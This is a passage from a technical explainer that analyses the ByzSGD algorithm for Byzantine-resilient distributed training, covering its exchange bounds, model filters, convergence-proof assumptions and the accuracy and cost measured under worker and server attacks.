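$$\lVert \theta_\tau^{A} - \theta_\tau^{B}\rVert \ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} 3\,\eta_t\, D_t$$

The next step uses an assumption called Lipschitz continuity of the gradient. If the model moves by some distance, the true gradient changes by at most $l$ times that distance. The constant $l$ is large when the loss curves sharply. Suppose that no two honest models are ever more than $\Delta$ apart. Then the honest gradients differ by at most $l\Delta$. Since the learning rate only falls during training, its first value $\eta_1$ can stand in for all later ones:

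$$\lVert \theta_\tau^{A} - \theta_\tau^{B}\rVert \ \le\ 3\,\eta_1\, l\,\Delta\,\tau$$

The gap stays within $\Delta$ as long as $3\eta_1 l\tau \le 1$, which gives the limit:

$$T \ \le\ \frac{1}{3\,\eta_1\, l}$$

Since $\Delta$ cancels, the operator doesn't need to know how far apart the models may drift. With $l = 10$, the copies may take three steps between exchanges at a learning rate of 0.01, and 33 at a learning rate of 0.001. El-Mhamdi and colleagues used $T = 333$ in their main experiments, which corresponds to $\eta_1 l$ of about 0.001.

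They describe the limit as a safety bound, but the derivation omits sampling noise. It treats the distance between two honest gradients as if it came entirely from the distance between the models. If that were so, branches with identical models would send identical gradients, whereas in fact each branch draws its own mini-batch. Let $s$ be the largest difference that sampling alone can cause between two honest gradients. Repeating the derivation with $l\Delta + s$ in place of $l\Delta$ gives:

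$$T \ \le\ \frac{1}{3\,\eta_1\, l}\cdot\frac{l\Delta}{l\Delta + s}$$

The limit falls to half if noise contributes as much as the difference between models, and to a tenth if noise contributes nine times as much. The full convergence proof in the same paper does include a noise term.

The derivation also assumes that the two models start out identical. They are at the beginning of training, but an exchange brings the copies closer together without making them equal, so later scatter phases start with part of the allowed gap already used up. Finally, nobody knows $l$ in advance for a neural network, so the operator has to estimate it. The hospital group should therefore treat $1/(3\eta_1 l)$ as a ceiling and exchange models more often than that.

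### How the median brings the copies closer

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the exchange Distributed Median-based Contraction. Each server copy uses four models, at most one of them Byzantine. For any parameter, the two middle values therefore lie within the range of the honest values, and so does their average, the median. This means an exchange cannot widen the gap between the honest copies in any parameter. Whether it narrows the gap depends on which copies receive each other's models.

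Suppose copies A and B hold 0 for one parameter, copies C and D hold 1, and copy E is Byzantine. Each honest copy uses its own value and the first three that arrive. The table compares a favourable message pattern, in which every copy gets the values of both A and B, with an unfavourable one, in which each copy receives mostly values that match its own.

| Server copy | Values used, favourable pattern | New value | Values used, unfavourable pattern | New value |
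|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (holds 0) | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0, 0, 1, and 0 from E | 0 |
| B (holds 0) | 0, 0, 1, and −5 from E | 0 | 0, 0, 1, and 0 from E | 0 |
| C (holds 1) | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 1, and 1 from E | 1 |
| D (holds 1) | 0, 0, 1, and 0.4 from E | 0.2 | 0, 1, 1, and 1 from E | 1 |

In the favourable pattern, every median lies between 0 and 0.5 whatever E sends, so the gap shrinks by at least half. By symmetry, the same reduction occurs if every copy hears both C and D, with all medians between 0.5 and 1. In the unfavourable pattern, E equivocates by sending 0 to A and B and 1 to C and D, and the gap does not shrink.

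If each honest copy misses one of the other four at random, with equal chances, then in about 28 per cent of exchanges the honest copies all hear both A and B, or all hear both C and D. In the other 72 per cent, E can keep the gap at its full value of 1 if it knows which messages each copy will use. On average, the gap after one exchange is at most 0.86. The copies come together over time, but only because messages sometimes arrive in a favourable order. The convergence proof therefore assumes that every possible pattern of deliveries has some chance of occurring.

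The example also shows why the copies wait for $2f_{ps}+2$ models when $2f_{ps}+1$ would already give an honest majority. Suppose each copy used only three values: its own, one from another honest copy and one from E. If copy C held 1 and received 0 from A, E could send 1 and keep C's median at 1. E could do the same whichever honest copy C received a value from. With four values, C receives values from two other honest copies, and if both hold 0, its median cannot exceed 0.5.

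### From GuanYu to ByzSGD

ByzSGD combines two earlier algorithms, GuanYu and LiuBei. El-Mhamdi and colleagues described GuanYu in the first version of their paper, released in May 2019. Later that year, three of them presented LiuBei, a faster algorithm for synchronous networks, in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*. The June 2020 version of the first paper merges the two papers and introduces the name ByzSGD. El-Mhamdi and colleagues presented it at the Symposium on Principles of Distributed Computing that year and published the journal version in *Distributed Computing* in May 2022.

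GuanYu already replaced consensus with medians, but it used Multi-Krum to combine the gradients. Krum's proof requires more than $2f+2$ vectors, so a server copy must wait for at least $2f+3$ of them. It cannot safely wait for more than $n-f$, so $n$ must be at least $3f+3$. GuanYu set this minimum for both workers and servers. To tolerate two Byzantine branches and one Byzantine server copy, the hospital group would need nine branches and six copies. With its seven branches, it could tolerate only one Byzantine branch under GuanYu, but two under ByzSGD, because MDA requires fewer gradients than Multi-Krum.

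Later descriptions of GuanYu do not fully match its first version. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* gives a different rule, Bulyan, as an example of how GuanYu combines gradients. In that paper's experiments, GuanYu uses five server copies to tolerate one Byzantine copy, one fewer than the six given by $3f+3$.

The other main change is how often the servers communicate. In GuanYu, the server copies exchanged models and took the median at every step, so each step had three rounds of communication: models to workers, gradients to servers, and models between servers. Over 333 steps, that makes 999 rounds, compared with 666 for ordinary training with one server and 667 for ByzSGD with $T = 333$.

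GuanYu also assumed that the honest servers' models stay within a fixed distance of each other. The LiuBei paper argues that this may not always hold. LiuBei and ByzSGD instead limit how long the copies train between exchanges to keep this distance small.

### Fetching one model at a time

In asynchronous ByzSGD, each branch receives models from all the server copies at every step, even though it needs only one good model. LiuBei avoids most of this traffic when the network is synchronous, and ByzSGD adopted its method. Each branch fetches one model, tests it, and asks another server copy only if the model fails.

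The test works because a synchronous network guarantees that every honest server copy has received the branch's latest gradient. The branch can therefore estimate what the next model should look like. Let $\theta_t$ be the branch's current model and $g_t$ the gradient it has just sent. While the servers combine all the gradients, the branch takes a step with its own gradient alone:

$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

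It then fetches a model $\theta'$ from one server copy, computes a new gradient $g'$ at $\theta'$, and uses two filters to decide whether to accept $\theta'$. Each branch starts with a randomly chosen copy and moves to the next copy at every step.

If one of the five copies is Byzantine and each branch rejects its model every time, each branch fetches six models in five steps. For the largest network, the seven branches together download about 2 GB per step instead of 8.4 GB. Each branch must also compute a gradient for every model it rejects, because the Lipschitz filter uses the gradient at the fetched model.

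#### The Lipschitz filter

The Lipschitz filter checks how much the gradient has changed in relation to the length of the step that the branch expected:

$$k = \frac{\lVert g' - g_t\rVert}{\lVert \hat\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t\rVert}$$

The branch keeps a list of all its earlier values of $k$. It accepts a new model only if that model's $k$ is no higher than the $(n_{ps}-f_{ps})/n_{ps}$ quantile of the list. With five server copies, one of them Byzantine, this is the 80th percentile.

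The quantile explains why the filter needs $n_{ps} > 3f_{ps}$. The filter accepts about $n_{ps}-f_{ps}$ of every $n_{ps}$ models a branch fetches, and up to $f_{ps}$ of those accepted may come from Byzantine copies. That leaves at least $n_{ps}-2f_{ps}$ honest models, which must outnumber the $f_{ps}$ Byzantine ones. With five copies, one of them possibly Byzantine, a branch accepts about four of every five models, and at least three of those are honest.

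A filter of this kind could reject many honest models. The LiuBei experiments used four server copies and allowed for one Byzantine copy, so the threshold was the 75th percentile. If $k$ had stayed in the same range throughout training, the filter would have rejected about a quarter of the honest models. In a test without any Byzantine server, it never rejected more than 1 per cent, perhaps because $k$ fell during training.

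Late in a long training run, $k$ could also climb above most of its earlier values, even for honest models. Its numerator includes sampling noise, because the branch computes the two gradients on different mini-batches. Its denominator is the length of one update, which shrinks as the learning rate falls. The LiuBei test covered only 500 steps, so it provides little evidence about this.

#### The outlier filter

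The outlier filter checks how far the fetched model lies from the branch's own estimate. Let $s$ now stand for the step of the most recent exchange between server copies. The branch accepts the model only if:

$$\lVert \hat\theta_{t+1} - \theta'\rVert \ <\ \eta_s\lVert g_s\rVert\left(\frac{(3T+2)(n_w-f_w)}{4f_w} + 2\big((t-1)\bmod T\big)\right)$$

Both papers print the subscript as $T\cdot(t \bmod T)$. With $T = 333$, that would make a branch at step 5 use the gradient from step 1,665, so the subscript presumably should refer to the latest exchange.

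The factor $\eta_s\lVert g_s\rVert$ is the length of one update with the branch's own gradient, and the bracket is the number of such lengths the branch allows, which is the sum of three terms. According to the proof, two honest models can be $\frac{3T}{4}\cdot\frac{n_w-f_w}{f_w}$ update lengths apart just after an exchange. The MDA result can differ from the branch's own gradient by $\frac{n_w-f_w}{2f_w}$ lengths. Each later step in the scatter phase adds two more lengths.

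With seven branches, two of them Byzantine, and $T = 333$, the allowance is about 626 update lengths just after an exchange and grows to about 1,290 by the end of the scatter phase. This test is so loose that a Byzantine server could pass it with a model hundreds of update lengths away from the correct one. With $T = 10$, the allowance would grow from 20 to 38 update lengths, which is another reason to exchange models more often than the limit on $T$ requires.

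The test also becomes stricter as the declared number of Byzantine workers, $f_w$, increases, because $f_w$ is in the formula's denominator. When $f_w = 0$, the test has no finite limit. This follows from MDA's noise condition, which requires the honest gradients to be more alike when more workers may be Byzantine. If the gradients are noisier than the condition permits, an honest model could fail the test.

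#### Why a branch needs both filters

The Lipschitz filter can accept a model that is far from the correct one. The fetched model enters the formula for $k$ only through its gradient, so a distant model with a similar gradient passes. Suppose the loss is $1-\cos\theta$, whose gradient, $\sin\theta$, repeats every $2\pi$. A branch holds $\theta_t = 1$, and the learning rate is 0.1. A Byzantine server adds $200\pi$, about 628, to the correct model. The altered model has the same gradient as the correct one, so it passes the Lipschitz filter. The outlier filter rejects it because, with the settings above, the maximum distance allowed is between 53 and 109.

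The outlier filter can also accept a nearby model that gives a harmful gradient. Suppose the loss is $\theta^2/2$, so the gradient equals $\theta$. Again, $\theta_t = 1$ and the learning rate is 0.1, so the branch expects a model of 0.9. If an honest server sends 0.9, then $k = 0.1/0.1 = 1$. If a Byzantine server sends −1, the branch computes a gradient of −1, which points the wrong way for a model near 1. The outlier filter accepts this model because its distance from 0.9 is 1.9, far below the allowance of about 63. But $k = 2/0.1 = 20$, so the Lipschitz filter rejects it if earlier values of $k$ were near 1.

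The Lipschitz filter does not always catch a nearby model that has moved in the opposite direction to the one that reduces the loss, although El-Mhamdi and colleagues claim that it will. If the Byzantine server sends 1.1 in the same example, it has moved the model uphill by a normal step. The gradient changes by 0.1, as it would for the honest model, so $k$ is again 1. The distance from the estimate is 0.2, and the model passes both filters. It does little damage here, because the gradient at 1.1 still points towards the minimum. The filters limit how harmful an accepted model can be, but they cannot guarantee that an honest server sent it. According to the papers, the worst remaining attack is likely to be a model that looks legitimate and slows learning down.

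In the LiuBei experiments, one of four server copies attacked in the four ways described earlier. Some of its models passed one filter, but none passed both. Those attacks did not adapt to the filters, so an attacker who knows both formulas could probably do better.

### Exchanging models when every message arrives

Synchronous ByzSGD still has a gather phase every $T$ steps. Each server copy now receives all five models, and each branch also fetches the models of all five copies for that one step. An equivocating copy can exploit the odd number of values, so the exchange does not necessarily work better when no honest message is missing.

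Suppose again that A and B hold 0, C and D hold 1, and E sends 0 to A and B and 1 to C and D. A and B take the median of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which is 0. C and D take the median of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which is 1. In an asynchronous network, a lucky order of messages would sooner or later break this pattern, but in a synchronous network E can preserve the gap at every exchange. E can also create an even split where there was none. If the honest copies hold 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, E can send 0.3 to two of them and 0.7 to the other two, which leaves two copies at 0.3 and two at 0.7. Byzantine branches can widen the gap during each scatter phase, so an exchange that only preserves it is not enough.

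LiuBei used a different rule for its exchange, mean-around-median. For each parameter, the rule finds the median and averages the $n-f$ values closest to it, including the median itself. Against the attack just described, A and B would average 0, 0, 0 and 1 to get 0.25, while C and D would get 0.75, which halves the gap. But E can adapt by sending −0.99 to A and B. Their median is still 0, and the four closest values are 0, 0, −0.99 and one of the 1s, which average 0.0025. If E sends 1.99 to C and D, they get 0.9975, and the gap is still 0.995.

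The ByzSGD paper is inconsistent about which of these rules the synchronous version uses. Its text specifies the median for servers and workers, but its pseudocode for synchronous workers uses mean-around-median, apparently left over from LiuBei. A trimmed mean would resist both attacks. If each copy drops the highest and lowest of the five values and averages the other three, every honest copy ends between one third and two thirds, whatever E sends.

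## What the convergence proof shows and assumes

According to the main theorem about ByzSGD, the gradient of the loss at every honest server copy tends to zero as training goes on:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\ \lVert \nabla L(\theta_t^{(i)})\rVert = 0 \quad \text{for every honest copy } i$$

Where the gradient is zero, the loss is flat, so training has no direction in which to adjust the model. The model there may not be the best one, but theorems about neural networks rarely guarantee more. El-Mhamdi and colleagues first argue that the honest copies end up with nearly the same model, and then that each copy's model changes almost as it would in ordinary training with one honest server.

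### How the copies come together

To measure how far apart the honest copies are, the proof takes the gap between the highest and lowest honest value of each parameter and adds up the gaps:

$$\Delta_t = \sum_{k=1}^{d}\ \max_{i,j}\ \bigl|\theta_t^{(i)}[k] - \theta_t^{(j)}[k]\bigr|$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters. The sum $\Delta_t$ cannot rise in an exchange, since the median never widens the gap in any single parameter. An exchange can, however, increase the ordinary distance between two models, which would be a more obvious measure. Suppose there are five honest copies, one Byzantine copy and ten parameters, and for each parameter a different pair of honest copies holds 1 while the other three hold 0. Any two honest copies are then $\sqrt 6$, or about 2.45, apart. If each copy takes the median of five models, the Byzantine copy can leave two honest copies 3 apart, because the medians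 mix entries from different models.

To show that the sum also falls, El-Mhamdi and colleagues look for a favourable pattern of deliveries, meaning a list of which honest models reach which honest copies. For each parameter, at least one pattern shrinks the gap to three quarters of its size or less, whatever the Byzantine copies send. They assume that every possible pattern occurs with probability at least $\rho$, a fixed positive number. With probability at least $\rho$ the gap therefore falls by a quarter, and otherwise it does not grow. On average, an exchange multiplies it by at most

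$$\tfrac34\,\rho + (1-\rho) = 1-\frac{\rho}{4}$$

Different parameters may need different patterns, but averages can be added, so the same factor applies to the whole sum.

Training pushes the copies apart again. The branches compute their gradients at medians that are at most $\Delta_t$ apart, so their true gradients differ by at most $l\Delta_t$. Sampling adds at most $2(n_w-f_w)\sigma'$ on average, where $\sigma'$ bounds the average error of one honest worker's gradient. MDA can triple the total. The proof then allows every parameter to change by as much as the whole vector does, which brings in a factor of $d$:

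$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{t+1}] \ \le\ \Bigl(1 + 3d\,\eta_t\, l - \frac{\rho}{4}\Bigr)\Delta_t + 6d\,\eta_t\,(n_w-f_w)\,\sigma'$$

Both widening terms contain the learning rate $\eta_t$, but the narrowing term does not. El-Mhamdi and colleagues require learning rates, such as $0.1/t$, that fall towards zero but have an infinite sum, so that training can still move the parameters any distance. Once the rate is low enough, the narrowing outweighs the widening and the spread tends to zero.

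This inequality includes an exchange at every step, whereas ByzSGD has one only every $T$ steps. The conclusion still holds because the widening over a whole scatter phase also vanishes as the learning rate falls, but the rate must be about $T$ times lower before the narrowing outweighs the widening.

For the second stage, El-Mhamdi and colleagues use the convergence proof that Blanchard and colleagues wrote for a single honest server. The proof requires a loss that is three times differentiable, which rules out networks with the common rectified linear units because these have a kink at zero. It also requires the loss to slope down towards the origin when the parameters are very large, which keeps them from growing without limit. Adding a penalty on large parameters meets this requirement.

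### Every pattern of deliveries must be possible

The assumption about $\rho$ is harder to satisfy. Each honest server copy in the hospital group uses its own model and three others, which may be all three of the other honest models, or any two of them plus the model from E, the Byzantine copy. That gives four possibilities for each honest copy and $4^4 = 256$ patterns for the four honest copies. The probabilities of these patterns add up to 1, so the least likely pattern has a probability of at most 1/256.

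With the minimum of $3f+2$ server copies, there are $2^{4f(f+1)}$ patterns. The table shows how quickly this number grows with $f$. If all patterns are equally likely and training causes no drift, the factor $1-\rho/4$ guarantees that the average spread has halved after the number of exchanges in the last column.

| Byzantine server copies | Server copies in total | Possible delivery patterns | Exchanges to halve the spread |
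|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 256 | 709 |
| 2 | 8 | 16.8 million | 46.5 million |
| 3 | 11 | 280 trillion | 780 trillion |

These numbers reflect the looseness of the proof more than the speed of the algorithm. In the worked example with five copies and random deliveries, each exchange multiplied the gap by at most 0.86 on average, which halves it in about five exchanges. The proof gives 709 exchanges because it counts only one favourable pattern, although many others would also work.

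Drift weakens the guarantee further. CifarNet, the default network in the ByzSGD experiments, has about 1.76 million parameters. If $l = 1$, $\rho = 1/256$ and the learning rate is $0.1/t$, the inequality guarantees no narrowing until about step 540 million, even with an exchange at every step. With an exchange every 333 steps, it guarantees none until roughly step 180 billion. The training runs in the same paper last about 1,400 steps, so the theorem does not explain why the copies stay together in those runs.

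The proof guarantees slow convergence, but only if nobody can choose which messages arrive first. It assumes that Byzantine copies can see the delivery pattern before they decide what to send, but cannot choose it.

In the stalled case, A and B hold 0 for one parameter, C and D hold 1, and E sends each copy its own value back. The gap stays at 1 as long as each honest copy receives a model from only one of the two honest copies on the other side. An intruder who controlled the network could cause this at every exchange by delaying one message to each honest copy until that copy had its four models. No message would be lost or need a long delay.

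In the main text, El-Mhamdi and colleagues state their assumption in a weaker form, that no pattern of network partitioning among the honest servers lasts forever. The stalled case shows that this is not enough. A could hear from C at one exchange and from D at the next, so that every pair of honest copies communicated regularly, and the gap would still never shrink.

Geography could produce the same stalled pattern without an intruder in the network. If the hospital group kept A and B in one city and C and D in another, the nearby model would normally arrive first. If E also answered promptly, A would have its own model, B's and E's, and would wait only for the faster of C and D. Byzantine branches could meanwhile widen the gap between the two cities' models by sending each city different gradients. Because the learning rates have an infinite sum, making each step smaller does not limit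 the total drift.

In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) note that ByzSGD needs every communication pattern between honest servers to occur eventually, and that their new work does not. The six of them include all five people who wrote the ByzSGD paper. In the new work, the adversary may delay messages, though not all of them indefinitely, which is much closer to what "asynchronous" normally means in distributed computing. By comparison, ByzSGD's claim to need no assumptions about communication delays looks too strong.

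The proof for synchronous networks has a different problem. Every honest model arrives, so the proof cannot rely on randomness in which models arrive, and E can preserve an even split at each exchange by equivocating. The proof starts from a bound on the distance between honest models, but that bound already assumes that an exchange brings them close. The next step is that the bound tends to zero because the gradients do, "based on" the guarantees of SGD. But the proof still has to show that the gradients tend to zero with several servers, and gradients from mini-batches generally do not, because of sampling noise.

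### Five server copies or nine

The main text requires at least $3f_{ps}+2$ server copies. In the appendix of the preprint, however, the analysis of how the median narrows the spread begins with a stricter condition on the quorum:

$$2f_{ps}+2 \ \le\ q_{ps}\ \le\ \left\lfloor\frac{n_{ps}-f_{ps}}{2}\right\rfloor \quad\Rightarrow\quad n_{ps}\ \ge\ 5f_{ps}+4$$

That would require nine server copies to tolerate one Byzantine copy and 14 to tolerate two, whereas the main text gives five and eight. The hospital group's five copies do not meet this condition, because they need a quorum of four and it allows a quorum of at most two.

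The condition comes from how the proof constructs a favourable pattern. The proof divides the honest copies into those below and those above the middle of the range for one parameter. It then needs $q_{ps}-f_{ps}$ honest copies on the same side, whose models everyone can receive. With five server copies, it needs three on one side, but the four honest copies may split two and two.

A small change repairs the argument, because only half of each quorum needs to come from one side. This repair comes from an independent check, not from the paper.

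Suppose the low side has at least as many honest copies as the high side, and every honest copy uses four models, at least two of which are low. When each honest copy sorts its four values, the second is at or below the middle of the honest range. The third is no higher than the top of that range, since only one value can be Byzantine. The median is the average of these two, so it lies at most three quarters of the way up the range, and it cannot fall below the range. The gap therefore shrinks by at least a quarter, which is the bound in the original lemma.

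The same reasoning works for any number of Byzantine copies. The larger side contains at least half of the $n_{ps}-f_{ps}$ honest copies, and the quorum is no larger than $n_{ps}-f_{ps}$, so that side has enough models to fill half of every quorum. These models fit even if every quorum also includes all $f_{ps}$ Byzantine models, because $q_{ps}\ge 2f_{ps}+2$. The factor $1-\rho/4$ therefore holds with $3f_{ps}+2$ copies, and the hospital group can keep its five copies.

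This also removes a smaller flaw in the delivery assumption. Read literally, the assumption fails if E always answers first, because then no honest copy ever uses all three of the other honest models, so some of the 256 patterns never occur. The repaired argument needs only the 81 patterns in which every honest copy uses E's model.

The 2022 journal version still states the requirement as more than $3f_{ps}+1$ servers, or at least $3f_{ps}+2$. Its abstract calls the result "asymptotically optimal", where the preprint has "optimal". The new wording is more accurate because five servers tolerate one faulty server, eight tolerate two, and the tolerated fraction approaches one third only as the number of servers grows. The abstract does not show whether the journal proof drops the stricter condition. The condition remains in the preprint, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues last revised in June 2020.

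### Convergence to a region

There is a plainer difficulty with the theorem. Among their assumptions, El-Mhamdi and colleagues require the gradient at every honest server to stay above a positive threshold, where $C$ is some constant:

$$\lVert \nabla L(\theta_t^{(i)})\rVert \ \ge\ 9\,(n_w-f_w)\,\sigma' + \frac{C\,d\,l^2}{\rho}$$

A gradient that always exceeds a positive number cannot tend to zero. Taken literally, the assumption contradicts the conclusion.

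The last steps of the proof show where the threshold comes from. Let $\hat G_t$ be the update that a server copy really makes, including the effect of the exchange, with the sign chosen so that subtracting it gives the new model. Writing $B$ for the threshold, the proof arrives at:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\hat G_t\cdot\nabla L(\theta_t)\ \ge\ \lVert\nabla L(\theta_t)\rVert\,\bigl(\lVert\nabla L(\theta_t)\rVert - B\bigr)$$

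If the right-hand side is positive, the average update points downhill. The right-hand side is positive only when the gradient is longer than $B$. When the gradient is shorter, noise and Byzantine machines may together outweigh it, and the inequality doesn't guarantee the update's direction.

The argument supports convergence to a region where the gradient is no longer than about $B$. The model cannot stay well outside that region forever, because each step there lowers the loss on average by an amount proportional to the learning rate. These reductions would add up to infinity, but the loss cannot fall below zero. Inside the region, the model may wander or Byzantine machines may push it around. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge this when discussing their experiments, writing that MDA ensures convergence "only to a ball around the optimal solution".

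The region's size depends on $B$. With five honest branches, the first term of $B$ alone is $45\sigma'$, so the gradient must be at least 45 times as long as the typical sampling error. MDA's own noise condition requires about 0.8 times. Quadrupling the mini-batch only halves the error, so closing that gap would require batches roughly 3,200 times as large.

The other term is far worse. The paper gives no value for $C$, but the inequality for the spread allows a rough estimate. The spread settles at about $24\,d\,\eta_t\,(n_w-f_w)\,\sigma'/\rho$, where narrowing balances noise. An exchange can move a model by that much. Dividing this distance by the learning rate gives the resulting error in the update, which is about 54 billion times $\sigma'$ for CifarNet with five honest branches and $\rho = 1/256$. No mini-batch gradient is accurate enough to make that error small. Much of the excess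 comes from letting every parameter change by as much as the whole vector. For four honest copies, a standard inequality would replace $d$ with $3\sqrt d$, reducing the error to about 120 million times $\sigma'$.

So for a real network the theorem gives no useful bound on how good the final model will be. It combines several worst-case upper bounds, and actual training may do much better, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments. The proof is more useful as an explanation of the design, because it shows which effects must outweigh which others and why a falling learning rate and regular exchanges both matter.

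### One distribution for every branch

The proof also assumes that all workers draw their data independently from the same distribution. Each honest gradient is then an unbiased estimate of one true gradient, and two branches with identical models differ only through sampling noise, which a larger mini-batch reduces.

Branches with different patients have different gradients even without noise. In the later paper, El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure this by $K$, the largest difference between two honest machines' true gradients at the same model. Larger batches do not reduce $K$. Adding $K$ to the ByzSGD proof would mean including it wherever the distance between honest gradients appears, and it would not shrink during training.

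A one-parameter example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose there are five honest branches and no sampling noise. Three branches have the loss $(\theta-1)^2/2$, which is lowest at 1, and the other two have $(\theta+1)^2/2$, which is lowest at −1. Their gradients are $\theta-1$ and $\theta+1$, so $K = 2$. The average honest loss is lowest at 0.2.

The two Byzantine branches answer promptly and send $\theta+1$, the same gradient that two of the five honest branches send. Each server copy waits for five gradients, so it uses these two and three from the honest branches, and MDA averages the three gradients closest together. In nine of the ten possible sets of three honest branches, at least one branch sends $\theta+1$, so MDA has three identical gradients to average and returns $\theta+1$. In the tenth set, all three honest branches send $\theta-1$, and MDA returns that instead. If all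 ten sets are equally likely, the average update is $0.9(\theta+1)+0.1(\theta-1) = \theta+0.8$, and the model settles around −0.8.

At that point the average honest gradient is −1, which is far from zero, even though no branch has sent a gradient that looks out of place and every honest server copy has followed the protocol.

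## Measured accuracy and cost

The convergence proof gives no useful bound on the quality of a real model, so the evidence for ByzSGD comes largely from experiments. El-Mhamdi and colleagues ran them on Grid5000, a French research testbed, usually with up to 20 workers and six servers. Each machine had two ten-core processors and two 10-gigabit network connections. The machines learned to classify either handwritten digits (MNIST, 70,000 images) or small colour pictures (CIFAR-10, 60,000 images). The networks had between 80,000 and 63 million parameters, but the larger ones were used mainly to measure speed. The accuracy experiments used CifarNet by default, trained on CIFAR-10 with a model exchange every 333 steps.

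### Results without an attack

ByzSGD's final accuracy was about 5 per cent lower than that of ordinary TensorFlow training with one server and no protection. The gap was wider with a mini-batch of 100 than with one of 250. El-Mhamdi and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to MDA.

With the larger mini-batch, TensorFlow reached 60 per cent accuracy in 268 seconds. The slowest version of ByzSGD took about 32 per cent longer, or roughly 354 seconds.

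That figure is for CifarNet, and the overhead varies a good deal between networks. Measured in updates per second, it was 24 to 176 per cent for synchronous ByzSGD and 28 to 220 per cent for the asynchronous version. An overhead of 220 per cent means that each update takes 3.2 times as long. The synchronous version was up to 70 per cent faster than the asynchronous one because each worker usually downloads one model per step instead of several. The gains were largest on large networks.

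*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* gives similar results for LiuBei, the forerunner of synchronous ByzSGD. LiuBei took about 24 per cent longer than TensorFlow to converge. It needed as many updates as GuanYu to reach a given accuracy but processed up to 70 per cent more of them per second. Synchronous ByzSGD has the same speed advantage over asynchronous ByzSGD, which is odd because asynchronous ByzSGD needs a third fewer rounds of communication than GuanYu. The two papers share three authors, a testbed and several identical results, so they do not independently confirm each other.

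### When workers send slightly wrong gradients

For Byzantine workers, El-Mhamdi and colleagues chose an attack called "A Little Is Enough", which Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg published in 2019. Instead of sending something extreme, the Byzantine workers shift each entry of the gradient by a small multiple of the honest workers' spread. If $\bar g[k]$ is the honest average for parameter $k$ and $\sigma[k]$ is the standard deviation of the honest values, they all send:

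$$\bar g[k] - z\,\sigma[k]$$

The damage depends on how noisy the honest gradients are. Suppose five honest branches send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.14. With $z = 1.4$, the two Byzantine branches send 0.80, and MDA returns 0.86, which still has the correct sign. If the honest branches instead send −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, the average is still 1, but the standard deviation rises to 1.41 and the Byzantine branches send −0.98. MDA then averages −1, −0.98, −0.98, 0 and 1 and returns −0.39, so the model moves in the wrong direction even though both forged values lie within the honest range.

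MDA's noise condition should rule out this failure. With two Byzantine workers out of seven, it requires the typical error to stay below 1.25 times the gradient's length. Of the two sets of gradients, only the first meets this requirement.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues ran the attack with four combinations of workers. The last column of the table follows from the noise condition.

| Workers | Byzantine workers | Byzantine share | Sampling error must stay below this multiple of the gradient's length |
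|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 11% | 4.0 |
| 21 | 3 | 14% | 3.0 |
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.75 |

The attack began to clearly reduce accuracy when more than about 20 per cent of the workers were Byzantine. With eight Byzantine workers out of 20, accuracy fell to around 40 per cent, compared with 67 per cent without an attack and 10 per cent for guessing. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call eight the maximum, although MDA's majority requirement would allow nine.

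The noise measurements described earlier explain the result. With five declared Byzantine workers out of 18, the error in the gradient estimate can be at most 1.3 times the gradient's length, and a mini-batch of 256 was too small to meet that limit. With eight Byzantine workers out of 20, the limit falls to 0.75. Since the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, meeting this lower limit would take a batch of more than about 770. In the experiments, El-Mhamdi and colleagues tried batches of up to 2,000 and found that larger ones made training more robust.

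So MDA failed only where its guarantee did not apply. But an operator who checked only the number of honest workers, 12 of 20, would have thought the system safe. The hospital group would also have to keep measuring the noise on its own scans, because the guarantee's condition becomes harder to meet as the gradient shrinks.

### When a server sends false models

In the server experiments, one Byzantine copy used the four attacks described earlier: reversed models, random weights, missing weights, and weights multiplied by 1.035. ByzSGD reached high accuracy under each attack. LiuBei was as accurate as it was without an attack.

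However, some of these systems had fewer servers than the ByzSGD theorem requires. The LiuBei experiments used four servers to tolerate one Byzantine server, which satisfies LiuBei's own rule of $3f_{ps}+1$, but ByzSGD needs five. The ByzSGD paper's filter tests also used four. The successful results with four servers are encouraging, but they do not test the configuration that the proof covers.

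Another experiment used ten honest servers and raised the declared number of Byzantine servers from zero to three, although the theorem requires 11 servers to allow for three. This did not change the number of steps to convergence and added only a little time. The experiment measured the overhead of allowing for three Byzantine servers, but it did not test whether ByzSGD can tolerate them.

#### How often the filters reject honest models

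Without an attack, the filters in synchronous ByzSGD rejected at most 1 per cent of honest models. With a Byzantine server, the rate stayed below 3.5 per cent for every attack except the reversed-model attack.

Reversed models caused many more false rejections, especially when the servers exchanged models every 50 steps or less often. El-Mhamdi and colleagues put the upper limit at 25 per cent, which they attribute to one of the four servers being Byzantine. A Byzantine server can therefore waste bandwidth even when the workers reject its models.

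#### How often the servers should exchange models

Without an attack, the number of steps between exchanges, $T$, had almost no effect on accuracy after a given number of updates. A larger $T$ saved time because the servers communicated less.

Under the reversed-model attack, however, training with an exchange at every step was slower but most stable, particularly towards the end. Larger values of $T$ made the accuracy fluctuate more as training approached a minimum, although training still converged with $T = 333$. This supports the earlier advice to exchange models more often than the theoretical limit on $T$ requires.

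### When workers and servers attack together

El-Mhamdi and colleagues report the worker attacks and the server attacks separately. Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues (2020) combined them in their paper on Garfield, a software library that adds Byzantine resilience to TensorFlow and PyTorch. They trained CifarNet with 11 workers and three servers, including one Byzantine worker and one Byzantine server. In one run, these two machines sent random values. In another, they multiplied the correct gradient or model by −100.

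Ordinary training and a system designed to survive only server crashes failed under both attacks. Garfield's replicated servers reached what Guerraoui and colleagues describe as normal, high accuracy after 20 passes through the data.

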